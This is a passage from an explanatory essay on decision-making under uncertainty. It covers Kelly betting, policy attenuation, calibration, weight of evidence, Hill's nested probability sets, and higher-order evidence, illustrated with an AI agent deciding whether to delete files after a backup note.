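This is highest when q/(1 + f) = (1 − q)/(1 − f), which gives

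f = 2q − 1

The gambler should stake nothing at 50% confidence, 20% of the capital at 60%, 80% at 90%, and everything only when certain.

Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of capital rather than expected capital. It assumes that winnings are reinvested. Kelly also imagined a gambler who may bet one dollar a week and cannot reinvest winnings. This gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value each week, because the results add up instead of multiplying. Similarly, an agent that funds each experiment from the proceeds of the last should commit more as it becomes more confident, while an agent that answers unrelated questions for points should answer whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold.

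### Doubt about one's own effect

An agent may know what it wants to change but not how much its action will change it. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, studied this problem in economic policy and found that a policy-maker who is unsure of a policy's effect should usually respond less strongly.

A simple version of the model shows why. A central bank wants to raise output by 4%, and each one-point cut in interest rates raises it by 2% on average. If the effect were certain, the bank should cut rates by two points. Suppose instead that the effect varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, so that a larger cut makes the outcome less predictable. If the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, the expected harm from a cut of u points is

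(4 − 2u)² + u²

The first term is the squared average miss, and the second is the variance that the cut adds. The total is lowest at u = 1.6, where it is 3.2, compared with 4 for the full two-point cut. In general, the bank should multiply the response it would make under certainty by b²/(b² + s²), where b is the average effect and s its standard deviation. The response shrinks gradually as the effect becomes more uncertain, with no threshold at which the bank suddenly acts. An agent about to run a bulk command without knowing how many files it will match has a similar reason to start small.

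The result holds only for a single decision, when the harm grows with the square of the distance from the target and the uncertainty is about the effect of the action. Shupp (1976) showed in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies* that uncertainty about a separate disturbance added to the outcome does not change the best response.

The policy's effect must also be unrelated to other disturbances. *Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) notes that Brainard recognised this. If rate cuts work best when the economy is otherwise at its weakest, a larger cut makes the outcome more predictable. In the example above, a covariance of −3 between the effect and the disturbance would raise the best cut to 2.2 points, which is larger than the best cut under certainty.

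Over several periods, uncertainty can call for bolder action even without such a relation. Shupp found that the best response is stronger when it is uncertain how the economy moves by itself. Any gap that remains today grows or shrinks by an unknown factor tomorrow, so closing more of it now leaves less exposed to that uncertainty. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) found a similar result in a model of the Australian economy, mainly because of uncertainty about how long shocks last. But *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy* (2013), using a model of the American economy, found that uncertainty about the effects of policy made the best response weaker. Maximising expected value therefore does not always mean doing less when in doubt.

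Uncertainty can also justify boldness when an agent can learn by trying. Suppose an agent has ten similar tasks and a method that works 60% of the time. A new method either always works or never does, with equal odds. For a single task, the agent should use the familiar method, since 60% is better than 50%. For ten tasks, it should try the new method once and keep it if it works. It then completes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (9 × 0.6) = 7.7 tasks on average, compared with 6 if it never experiments. The experiment is worthwhile because the agent doesn't know whether the new method works. If it knew that the method worked exactly half the time, it would have no reason to try it. The possible loss from an experiment also has to be small. Deleting the originals would reveal whether the backup exists, but the agent could lose 50 points.

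### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 10, and an agent answers a batch of questions at 95% confidence. It expects to gain 0.45 points per answer, but if it is right only 80% of the time, it loses an average of 1.2 points per answer and would have done better to abstain. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that calibration provides and this overconfident agent lacks. The first, "no surprises", is that the agent gets the average result it expects. The second, "no regrets", is that no other way of turning its probabilities into actions would do better than choosing the action with the highest expected value.

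When stakes are high, a small calibration error can turn an expected gain into a loss. With L = 100, an agent that is 99.5% confident but right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.025. It expects to gain about half a point per answer but loses about two on average. Overconfidence also ruins Kelly's gambler if he trusts a wire that is right 60% of the time as if it were right 80% of the time. He then stakes 60% of his capital on each bet, and his capital shrinks by about 8% per bet in the long run. The correct stake would have made it grow by 2%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule also fails to give the best trade-off between errors and rejections if the estimated probabilities contain errors.

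How much calibration an agent needs depends on the choices it faces. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced a standard called decision calibration. Predictions meet it for a given set of decision-makers if all of them can use the predictions to work out correctly how much they will lose on average:

average loss if outcomes followed the predictions = average loss with the real outcomes

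The equation must hold for every pairing of a loss function in the set with a decision rule that is best for at least one loss function in the set. Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the top answer is exactly what someone needs to choose between answering and saying "I don't know".

Other choices require more than calibrated confidence in the most likely outcome. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident that a skin lesion is a harmless mole, and is right in 80% of such cases. It assigns the remaining 20% probability to a second harmless condition, but the lesions it misdiagnoses are all melanomas. Its confidence in the top diagnosis is calibrated, but a doctor who relied on the full prediction to decide whether to treat would leave the melanomas untreated.

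Calibrating the whole range of probabilities would protect every decision-maker, but the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of categories. Zhao and colleagues showed that far less data is enough when decision-makers have a limited number of actions, because only errors that could change a decision matter. They tested their method on images of skin lesions in seven categories, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before recalibration, the hospital's true losses were generally much greater than the predictions implied. Afterwards, the two nearly matched. In a test with 500 randomly generated loss functions and three actions, recalibration improved the decisions only slightly.

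In 2024 Hu and Wu proposed measuring miscalibration by the most that any decision-maker could gain by adjusting the predictions before acting on them. Gopalan and colleagues report that this gain lies between the square of the ECE and the ECE itself, up to constant factors, when the stakes are scaled to a maximum of about 1. Nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite sample if every possible adjustment is allowed, but estimating it becomes practical if adjustments must keep the confidence scores in the same order.

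As Zhao and colleagues warn, these guarantees apply to averages, not to individual cases. They also apply only to decision-makers who use nothing but the prediction. Suppose an agent gives each of its notes a 99.5% chance of being right, and 99.5% of them are. It wrote 90% of the notes after inspecting a backup, and these are always right. The other 10% come from compacted summaries and are right 95% of the time. Based on the 99.5% figure alone, the agent should always delete immediately, which earns an average of 0.745 points per note. An agent that also considered where each note came from would check the ones from summaries and earn an average of 0.945.

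### Where the numbers come from

An agent can use expected value to choose an action only once it has probabilities and values for the outcomes, and it has to get those numbers some other way. The −50 in the backup example is an assumption, and a user who asks for a tidy disk rarely says what the files are worth. The agent can average over its guesses, though it still needs a basis for them. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that losing the files would mean a loss of 10 points and a 10% chance that it would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 109 points, and the agent should check unless it is more than 99.5% sure of the backup. It also has to estimate the burden of interrupting its user, because an agent that ignores this burden will ask about everything.

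Savage's theorem doesn't supply the probabilities either, because it requires preferences to be consistent with one another but not to fit the evidence. An agent that is certain of its two-word note can satisfy all seven conditions, though it would be reckless by Mason's standard. Ortega points out that an agent's estimate of its expected utility matches the true value if its model of its environment is correct, and that otherwise little can be said about how the estimate compares with the true value.

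An agent could take its probabilities from its record, but it would have to choose which part to use. It might find that 99.5% of all its notes are accurate, but only 95% of those in compacted summaries, and only 45% of summarised notes about copy commands that printed no confirmation. A note reading "backup completed" could belong to all three groups. The agent would delete the files if it used the first figure, check if it used the second, and leave them alone if it used the third. The narrowest group fits the case best, but it may contain only a handful of notes, and the agent can't tell how many from the percentage alone.

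## Weight of evidence as part of the standard

Suppose two agents find the note "backup completed", and both put the probability that the backup exists at 0.995. The first has followed up 5,000 notes from the same process and found 4,975 of them accurate. The second has only the note and a general impression that such notes are reliable. At 0.995, deleting the originals is worth 0.745 points on average and checking first is worth 0.495, so on the expected-value view both agents should delete. On a rival view, the second agent should check first because its estimate is based on so little evidence.

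In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence, which is how strongly it favours one answer over another, from its weight, which is how much evidence there is. He suspected that weight should affect what people do. But *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, by the decision theorist Brian Hill (2019), points out that Keynes found its role in choice "highly perplexing" and knew of no principle for deciding how much influence it should have.

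### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the problem with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A player chooses an urn and a colour, and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn is that colour. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer the urn whose contents they know.

No set of probabilities fits these preferences. Someone who is indifferent between red and black in the unknown urn must give each a probability of 0.5, the same as in the known urn. But someone who prefers the known urn for either colour must give red and black in the unknown urn less than 0.5 each, so the two probabilities don't add up to 1.

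Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, thinks the preference is reasonable, though a strict defender of expected value has to call it a mistake. Hill gives a parallel medical case. A doctor believes that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support that figure, while the other's contradict one another and two-thirds is only the doctor's best guess. Maximising expected value means making the same recommendation for both, but it doesn't seem unreasonable to be more cautious with the patient whose tests conflict.

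### Nested sets of probabilities

Hill builds on the older idea of representing a person's beliefs by a set of probabilities instead of one. The person believes whatever holds under every probability in the set. If the set's probabilities for rain range from 10% to 80%, the person believes the chance of rain is in that range and nothing more exact.

A single set makes confidence all or nothing, since the committee either agrees or doesn't. Hill therefore uses a series of sets, each containing the one before. The larger the set, the more confidence the person has in what its members agree on. The two agents' beliefs about the backup might look like this.

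| Confidence level | Agent with the long record | Agent with the single note |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Medium | 0.994 to 0.996 | 0.98 to 0.998 |
| High | 0.993 to 0.997 | 0.90 to 0.999 |

Both agents have the same best estimate, but they need ranges of different widths around it to be confident. For the agent with the long record, 0.993 to 0.997 is roughly the standard 95% interval for 4,975 successes in 5,000 attempts. The other agent's ranges are judgments.

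Hill connects these sets to action with the maxim that the higher the stakes of a decision, the more confidence a belief needs to play a role in it. What Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient matches each decision to one of the sets, with higher stakes calling for a larger set. This answers Keynes's question, because weight determines which beliefs an agent may rely on.

The agent still needs a rule for choosing when the members of the set disagree. One option is to work out each action's expected value under every probability in the set, and choose the action whose lowest figure is highest. In symbols, the value of an action f is

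V(f) = min EUₚ(f), over all p in D(f)

where EUₚ(f) is the expected value of f if the probability is p, and D(f) is the set that the stakes call for. In the backup case, deleting and checking are both worth least at the bottom of the range, while leaving the files alone is always worth 0. If losing the files is serious enough to call for high confidence, and the agent uses that set for every option, the results are as follows.

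| Agent | Range used | Delete, worst case | Check, worst case | Leave | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long record | 0.993 to 0.997 | 0.643 | 0.493 | 0 | Delete |
| Single note | 0.90 to 0.999 | −4.1 | 0.4 | 0 | Check |

Suppose the agent could rebuild the files with some effort, so that losing them would subtract 10 points instead of 50, and medium confidence is enough. For the agent with the single note, the worst case for deleting is then 0.98 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78, against 0.48 for checking, so it deletes. If it used the single set 0.90 to 0.999 for every decision, it would still check. Critics complain that the ordinary worst-case rule is too cautious for small decisions, and Hill's nested sets largely avoid this problem.

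Under another rule, an agent prefers one action to another only if the first has the higher expected value at every probability in the set. If the set runs from 0.90 to 0.999, the agent with the single note can rule out leaving the files alone, because checking is better throughout the range. It can't decide between checking and deleting, because checking is better at 0.90 and deleting is better at 0.999. In a talk, Hill (2016) interprets such a gap in an agent's preferences as a reason to defer the decision, which an AI agent could do by asking its user.

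### Who decides how cautious to be

Hill treats the sets as beliefs and the cautiousness coefficient as a taste. Two people can agree on how well supported a claim is and still disagree about how much support a billion-dollar bet requires. With a single set, nobody can tell whether a narrow range reflects better information or more willingness to take risks. Hill recommends that in public decisions experts supply the sets and policy-makers decide how much confidence to demand. Under the same division, an AI agent would report how well supported its beliefs are, and its developer or user would decide how much support the agent needs before deleting something.

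The theory also suggests another way to describe Brown's surgeon, who knew in the clinic which kidney was diseased but still ought to check the records before cutting. Her beliefs can be the same in the operating theatre as in the clinic, but in the theatre she needs more confidence in a belief before she relies on it. The philosopher Brad Armendt, in *Pragmatic Interests and Imprecise Belief*, similarly warns against assuming that high stakes weaken a belief when they may only make the believer more careful.

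A traditional argument against departing from ordinary probabilities is that doing so exposes people to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Hill replies that the argument assumes people will buy and sell a bet at the same price, and that the price rises in proportion to the prize. Neither assumption seems rationally required. Someone who knows only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white balls might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, and refuse to sell it for less than $800,000. The same person might pay more than 10 cents for the bet if the prize were $1.

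Hill drops both assumptions and requires only that people who accept certain odds at high stakes also accept them at lower ones. Together with two weak conditions on buying bets, this implies that they price bets as if they had nested sets and used the worst-case rule, and that no one can make a Dutch book against them.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, already reports probability and weight of evidence separately. Its 2010 guidance, reproduced in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025), gives authors a likelihood scale with seven main terms.

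| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and on how far the sources agree. The guidance warns readers not to treat confidence as a probability. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill write in *Climate Change Assessments* that authors may omit the level when it is high or very high, so a probability that appears alone implies at least high confidence.

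The panel's 2021 report used both scales for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide. It said the figure was likely between 2.5 and 4°C (high confidence) and very likely below 5°C (medium confidence).

On Hill's analysis, each confidence level corresponds to one of the nested sets, and a policy-maker should use only the findings that reach the level the decision requires. If medium confidence is enough, the chance of more than 5°C is at most 10%. If the decision requires high confidence, the policy-maker has to set that finding aside. The remaining finding puts at least 66% of the probability between 2.5 and 4°C, so the chance of more than 5°C could be as high as 34%. Using the same report, a planner designing a flood barrier to protect a city might therefore have to allow for more than three times the risk that a planner making a minor, reversible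 decision would. Hill recommends that authors answer the same question at several confidence levels, so that readers can choose.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of this proposal, argues that climate scientists couldn't carry it out. They would have to collect every plausible probability distribution for a quantity and sort them into tiers, but for most quantities nobody has worked out even one distribution that combines all the evidence. There is also no accepted principle for sorting them. If every distribution takes account of all the available evidence, they all rest on the same evidence, so its weight can't be used to rank them.

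Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that they never committed to a particular procedure for producing confidence judgments, and that the panel's Sixth Assessment Report used a version of the disputed procedure. This answers the claim that the procedure can't be carried out, but leaves open how to justify the sorting. An agent with a single note has the same problem, because its choice depends on where it sets the bottom of its range. It chose 0.90, but if it had chosen 0.991 it would have deleted the files.

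Two authors may also mean different things by "high confidence", so Hill's 2019 paper proposes a common yardstick. It uses an urn of 20 balls, each red or blue. Someone has repeatedly drawn a ball and put it back, and exactly half the draws were red. The more draws there have been, the more confident one should be that the next draw has at least a 40% chance of being red. An expert can then express confidence in a climate finding as the number of draws that would justify the same confidence in that claim about the urn. Two experts who both say 100 have the same level of confidence, even if one calls it "medium" and the other "high".

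### Passing up a sure gain

The best-known attack on sets of probabilities comes from the philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Someone whose probability of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10% to 80% hears that two bets are coming, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

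Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it makes no sense to refuse both. Someone with a single probability of rain never refuses both, since Bet A is favourable whenever that probability is below 60% and Bet B whenever it is above 40%. But for someone with the range 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other. Many of the rules for choosing with sets of probabilities therefore allow this person to refuse Bet A and then Bet B.

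Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45%. But Elga sees no reason why evidence too vague to justify an exact probability should justify exact betting odds. Another is to say that refusing Bet A narrows the range to between 60% and 80%, which makes Bet B attractive. That would mean changing one's mind about the weather without learning anything about it. A third is to refuse Bet A and plan to accept Bet B. Elga objects that Bet B has the same consequences whether someone has refused Bet A or was never offered it, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

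The worst-case rule survives the argument if the person looks ahead. After accepting Bet A, they could add Bet B for a certain $5 or keep Bet A alone, which has an expected value of −$5 if the chance of rain is 80%, so they would add Bet B. After refusing Bet A, they would refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing. They therefore accept Bet A and then Bet B. Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga conceded the point in a 2012 list of corrections, *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

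Rules that leave some choices open need a different defence. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires over a series of choices, and that people with sets of probabilities can still choose sensibly.

### Paying not to know

In the same corrections, Elga notes that the worst-case rule can also require someone to pay to avoid relevant information. In a variation on Ellsberg's unknown urn, between 10 and 90 of the 100 balls are red and the rest are black. A friend tosses a fair coin, draws a ball, hides both, and offers a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The chance of heads is 50%, so the bet is worth $2.50 on average, whatever is in the urn.

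Before the bet, the friend offers to say whether the results "match", meaning heads with a red ball or tails with a black one. If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the ball was red, so the chance of heads is now the unknown share of red balls, which could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If they don't match, it is the unknown share of black balls, which has the same range. With either answer, the bet's worst-case value is −$7.50, so the person refuses it and gets nothing. Someone who foresees this would pay up to $2.50 not to hear the answer.

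The person in the example is also inconsistent over time. Beforehand, they would like to commit to taking the bet whatever the friend says, but after hearing either answer they would back out. Someone who maximises expected value with a single probability never has a reason to pay to avoid such information, because they can always ignore it.

Hill accepts that any departure from expected value gives up one of its standard axioms, but thinks this is worthwhile when nobody can justify exact probabilities. His nested sets also reduce the problem. A $15 bet would require only low confidence, so the person could treat the urn as half red and take the bet after either answer. The problem returns when millions are at stake, which is also when refusing information could do the most harm. For example, an agent that used the rule for irreversible actions might have a reason not to open a log file.

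### How expected value already counts weight

Defenders of expected value also reply that weight already matters, because it determines how far new evidence would move a probability. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this resilience in 1977. Suppose the agent with the single note thinks there is a 95% chance that the process never writes a false note, and a 5% chance that one in ten of its notes is false. The agent's probability that any given note is true is then 0.995. If it finds one false note, that probability drops to 0.90. For the agent with 5,000 notes, one more false note would hardly change the probability.

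This makes a large difference if the agents expect to meet 1,000 notes from the same process. Either agent would earn 745 points on average by deleting every time without checking. But the agent with little evidence can do better by checking the first 50 backups. If all 50 exist, it deletes without checking from then on, and if any is missing, it checks every time. This earns about 945 points on average, because a bad process would almost certainly produce a missing backup within 50 notes. The agent with the long record would lose 12.5 points by checking the first 50, since it would learn nothing that could change its later choices. Maximising expected value therefore leads to different behaviour at the same probability, without needing sets.

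The reply also works for a single note if the agent can test the process before it acts. Finding out whether ten earlier notes were accurate would be worth about 0.15 points to the agent with little evidence and nothing to the other agent. The value of information depends on weight whenever the information is about a source's reliability.

In other cases, the agent's estimate of 0.995 may have been unjustified. If it considers every value from 0.90 to 0.999 equally plausible, its probability should be about 0.95. Checking then has the higher expected value, and the agent's mistake was to report an estimate near the top of its range. Some of the intuitive support for Hill's verdict on the backup may come from a suspicion that the agent made this mistake.

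Weight makes no difference to expected value when the choice comes up only once, the agent's average really is 0.995, and the agent can inspect only the backup itself. A perfect check is then worth 0.25 points to either agent, less than the half-point penalty for checking, so both should delete. Hill's point is that resilience concerns how beliefs respond to learning, so it can't justify treating the two agents differently here. A defender of expected value can reply that they should be treated the same, because agents in this position would earn more on average by deleting if their estimates of 0.995 are calibrated. But an agent with a single note has very little evidence that its estimate is calibrated.

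## Self-doubt as part of the standard

An agent may also have evidence that its estimates are badly calibrated. Suppose it is 99.5% sure that the backup exists, then learns that only 90% of the claims it has been this sure of were true. It has learned nothing new about the disk, but it would be odd to delete the files as if nothing had changed. On the fourth view of the standard, an agent must correct its beliefs for what it knows about its own reliability before acting on them.

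Philosophers call evidence about one's own reasoning "higher-order evidence", to distinguish it from evidence about the question at hand. They often discuss it using the example of a pilot at high altitude.

### Thin air

A pilot flying a small unpressurised plane works out from the instruments that there is enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond the planned one. The pilot is 99% sure of this, but then notices that the altimeter reads 10,500 feet. Above about 10,000 feet people are at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Its victims rarely notice it at first, and often feel particularly well. This pilot is unaffected and the calculation is correct, but the pilot has no way of telling.

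In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen argues that the pilot should become less confident about the fuel. The altimeter reading is unusual evidence because it gives only the pilot a reason for doubt. Someone on the ground with the same instrument readings and formula could trust the answer completely. By contrast, anyone looking at a wall who learns that a red lamp is shining on it has a reason to doubt that the wall is red.

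### Correcting a belief by its record

Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, gives an exact rule for how far to correct. It uses a calibration curve, which relates how sure a person is to how likely they are to be right:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Here q is a claim, P(q) is the person's confidence in it, and x is the level of that confidence. PR is objective probability, meaning how likely something is regardless of what anyone thinks. The vertical bar means "given that". So when this person is x sure of q, the objective probability of q is y. For a perfectly calibrated person, y equals x at every level.

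The re-calibration equation, which Roush calls Re-Cal, is

Pₙ₊₁(q) = Pₙ(q | Pₙ(q) = x and PR(q | Pₙ(q) = x) = y) = y

Pₙ is the person's confidence before accounting for the news about their reliability, and Pₙ₊₁ is their confidence afterwards. The middle expression is the confidence they should have in q, supposing that they are x sure of it and that the real chance of q when they are x sure is y. The equation sets their new confidence to y.

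Roush derives this from three assumptions. The first is that a person's confidence should obey the laws of probability. The second is that it should match what the person takes the objective chances to be, so someone who knows a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should be 70% sure it will. This is the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which Roush extends to chances that depend on some further fact, such as how sure the person is. The third is that when people learn something, they should adopt the confidence they already had on the supposition that it was true.

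The rule can also raise confidence. People who are right 80% of the time when they feel 60% sure should move up to 80%.

In the backup example, x is 0.995 and y is 0.90, so the agent should lower its confidence to 0.90. Deleting without a check has the higher expected value only when confidence is above 0.99, so the agent should now check first. If 90% is the right figure, an agent that ignores its record and deletes the files without checking does 4.5 points worse on average than one that checks.

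### When the record is thin

People seldom know their calibration curves. Roush points out that establishing even one region of a curve takes a lot of information, since the curve is specific to the person and the claim. If the agent's 90% accuracy comes from ten claims, one of them false, it may only have been unlucky, because an agent that is right 99.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of making at least one error in ten claims. If the 90% comes from a hundred claims, ten of them false, luck is not a serious explanation, because the chance of such an agent making that many errors is less than one in a billion.

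For uncertain evidence, Roush takes a weighted average. Suppose half the people at 10,500 feet get hypoxia, so the pilot is 50% sure that the original figure of 99% is reliable. If it isn't, the pilot has no idea in which direction the error lies or how large it is, and Roush uses the midpoint, 50%. The new confidence is

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

Roush suggests that this may be low enough to justify keeping to the original route. If the pilot had a 70% chance of being unreliable, their confidence would fall to 65%. Given a 50% chance of being unreliable, a pilot who started 70% sure would drop only to 60%, and one who started at 50% would stay there.

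The agent might likewise wonder whether its bad record applies to this backup. Perhaps a faulty tool caused most of the errors and someone has since repaired it. If w is the probability that the record still applies, its confidence should be

(1 − w) × 0.995 + w × 0.90

This is below 0.99 whenever w is more than about 5%. The agent's initial confidence is so close to the limit that a slight doubt about its own reliability makes it check.

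### Anton and Anna

Sliwa and Horowitz propose a different correction in *Respecting All The Evidence*. Their example is Anton, an anaesthesiologist who studies a patient's medical data and correctly concludes that the right dose is B. The hospital's chef then confesses to putting reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors whose reasoning is distorted this way pick the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but neither Anton nor the chef knows that.

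Their principle, Evidential Calibration, applies when the evidence favours a claim, meaning that a rational person would think it more likely true than false. A person's confidence in the claim should then equal the expected reliability of their educated guess that it is true. An educated guess is the answer they would give if forced to choose, and its expected reliability is the average of the reliabilities they consider possible, weighted by how likely each is. Anton should therefore be 60% sure of dose B.

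A simpler rule, which the philosopher Roger White discussed in 2009, would make people 60% sure of whatever they had concluded. Sliwa and Horowitz reject it because of the case of Anton's colleague Anna, who misreads the same data, picks dose A and hears the same confession. Anna would be fully rational under the simpler rule if she became 60% sure of A, but Evidential Calibration requires her to be 60% sure of B, because the data favour B.

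Roush's rule starts from the confidence a person actually has, so it would correct Anna's confidence in A. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush objects that Anna can't follow Evidential Calibration, because she doesn't know that she misread the data, and learning that she is 60% reliable doesn't let her work out which dose to be 60% sure of.

The two rules also differ in how they treat strong and weak evidence. Roush's correction depends on how sure the person was to begin with, since people can be badly overconfident at one level of confidence and accurate at another. Evidential Calibration leaves Anton at 60% whether his data support dose B to a degree of 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz admit that the strength of the evidence then matters little, but they think this is right. The premises of a mathematical proof support its conclusion as strongly as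 anything can, yet people who have reason to doubt their mathematics should still doubt the result.

If the agent has read its notes correctly, both rules make it 90% sure that the backup exists. If it has overlooked a later line reporting that the disk was full, Evidential Calibration requires it to doubt that the backup exists, while Roush's rule still gives 90%. The agent can follow only Roush's rule, since it doesn't know what it has missed. Evidential Calibration is more useful to someone reviewing the agent's reasoning afterwards, who can see the overlooked line.

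### The calculation was correct

Some philosophers deny that the pilot should become any less confident. The instrument readings and the formula together guarantee that there is enough fuel, and the altitude doesn't change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) divides these philosophers into two groups. Steadfasters, such as Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies, hold that an ideally rational pilot would remain sure of both the fuel and the calculation. Level-splitters, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, hold that the pilot should believe both that there is enough fuel and that the evidence probably doesn't support this belief.

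Christensen replies that a pilot who could still rely on the calculation could use it to dismiss any worry about hypoxia. The pilot could reason that the formula shows there is enough fuel, that the calculation gave this answer, and that the thin air has therefore done no harm. This argument is worthless because it relies on the reasoning that is in doubt. Christensen concludes that people must assess their reliability without using the reasoning they have grounds to distrust.

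Sliwa and Horowitz make a similar case against level-splitting. Suppose Anton works out doses for many patients and remains highly confident of each dose, while believing that his reasoning is only 60% reliable. He can then count every answer as right and conclude, without checking a single dose, that the mushrooms didn't affect him. An agent could likewise give itself an excellent record by marking each of its claims correct because it was sure of it. Under Evidential Calibration, Anton would be only 60% sure of each answer, so he couldn't credit himself with a better record than he expected.

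A harder objection is that self-doubt makes perfect reasoners less accurate. If the pilot always calculates correctly, each correction for hypoxia moves the pilot's confidence away from the truth. Miriam Schoenfield answers by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10.30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10, even though planning to leave at 10.30 would be better if they kept to it. Similarly, "believe whatever the evidence supports" is an excellent plan for anyone who can be sure of carrying it out, but a pilot who may be hypoxic can't be sure of that. Horowitz objects that by this test the best plan might be to eat a sandwich before thinking.

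Christensen grants that lowering one's confidence can break the laws of probability. Suppose the pilot knows two facts that together entail a third, but distrusts the deduction because of the altitude. The pilot should then be less sure of the third fact while remaining sure of the two that entail it. Christensen accepts that no response here is rationally perfect, but still thinks that losing confidence is clearly better.

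### Doubting the doubter

The pilot is still at 10,500 feet when correcting for hypoxia, so the correction may also be faulty. If the pilot applies the same 50% doubt to the corrected figure, it falls from 0.745 to 0.62. Repeating this gives 0.56, and further rounds bring the figure closer to 0.5, where the calculation has no effect on it.

Lasonen-Aarnio raises the same problem about rules. If evidence of impairment can override the rule "believe what the evidence supports", it can presumably also override the rule that says when to make exceptions, and so on without end. The only way to stop is to declare some rule beyond doubt, but then the original rule could have had that status from the start.

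Sliwa and Horowitz concede that they have no satisfactory answer for people with reason to doubt all their reasoning at once. Perhaps rationality requires nothing definite of them. Most doubts are narrower. Anton's mushrooms, for example, affect only his reasoning about doses. For doubts about the corrective rule itself, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. Elga exempts such rules from doubt, arguing that a person's most basic methods of forming beliefs have to recommend themselves. Christensen thinks people should follow the rule even when they have good reason to doubt it.

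In practice, people can often stop the regress by looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the reasoning in doubt. The pilot could measure their blood oxygen with a finger oximeter. The agent's record gives it a reason to distrust its confidence about backups, but not its ability to compare 0.90 with 0.99 or to open the backup folder.

### The forecaster who expects to be calibrated

In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved a result that seems to rule out re-calibration. He considered a forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast and whose probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, because someone who gives each of many days a 90% chance of rain expects rain on about 90% of them. If it has rained on only 60 of the last 100 such days, the forecaster has to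 regard this as bad luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, revising the forecasts because of the record, however bad, would make the forecaster incoherent.

Roush avoids this by using two probability functions. P represents what the person believes, and PR represents how likely things really are. The laws of probability apply to each function separately and don't require the two to agree. A person can therefore coherently be 99.5% sure of something while thinking that claims they hold with that much confidence probably have a 90% chance of being true. This violates the Principal Principle, and re-calibration removes the mismatch.

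Dawid's forecaster has also already taken every past result into account in today's forecast. These adjustments can be large. One of the agents in the discussion of resilience lowered its confidence from 0.995 to 0.90 after a single false note, and correcting for that note again would count the same evidence twice. An agent that has lost its history, or never followed up its claims, hasn't yet made any adjustment, so its record is new evidence for it.

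A coherent agent can still fail to learn from evidence that it is badly calibrated. If it starts out assigning zero probability to that possibility, it will attribute every failure to chance.

### Beliefs about what to believe

Dorst (2018) argues in *Higher-Order Uncertainty* that a person's beliefs can rationally differ from their beliefs about what they should believe. Dorst rejects the natural rule that a person's confidence in a claim should equal the average of the levels that might be rational, weighted by how likely each is to be the rational one. The rule is natural because someone who thinks they are probably too sure of something would seem to have a reason to become less sure.

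In Dorst's version of the hypoxia case, a pilot is 70% sure that 10,000 feet is a safe altitude. After a warning about hypoxia, the pilot knows that the rational level of confidence, given all the evidence, is either 70% or 60%. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 75% chance that it is 70%. The weighted average is 67.5%, but the pilot knows that 67.5% is not the rational level. The pilot can reasonably stay at 70%, while thinking that this may be too high and is certainly not too low.

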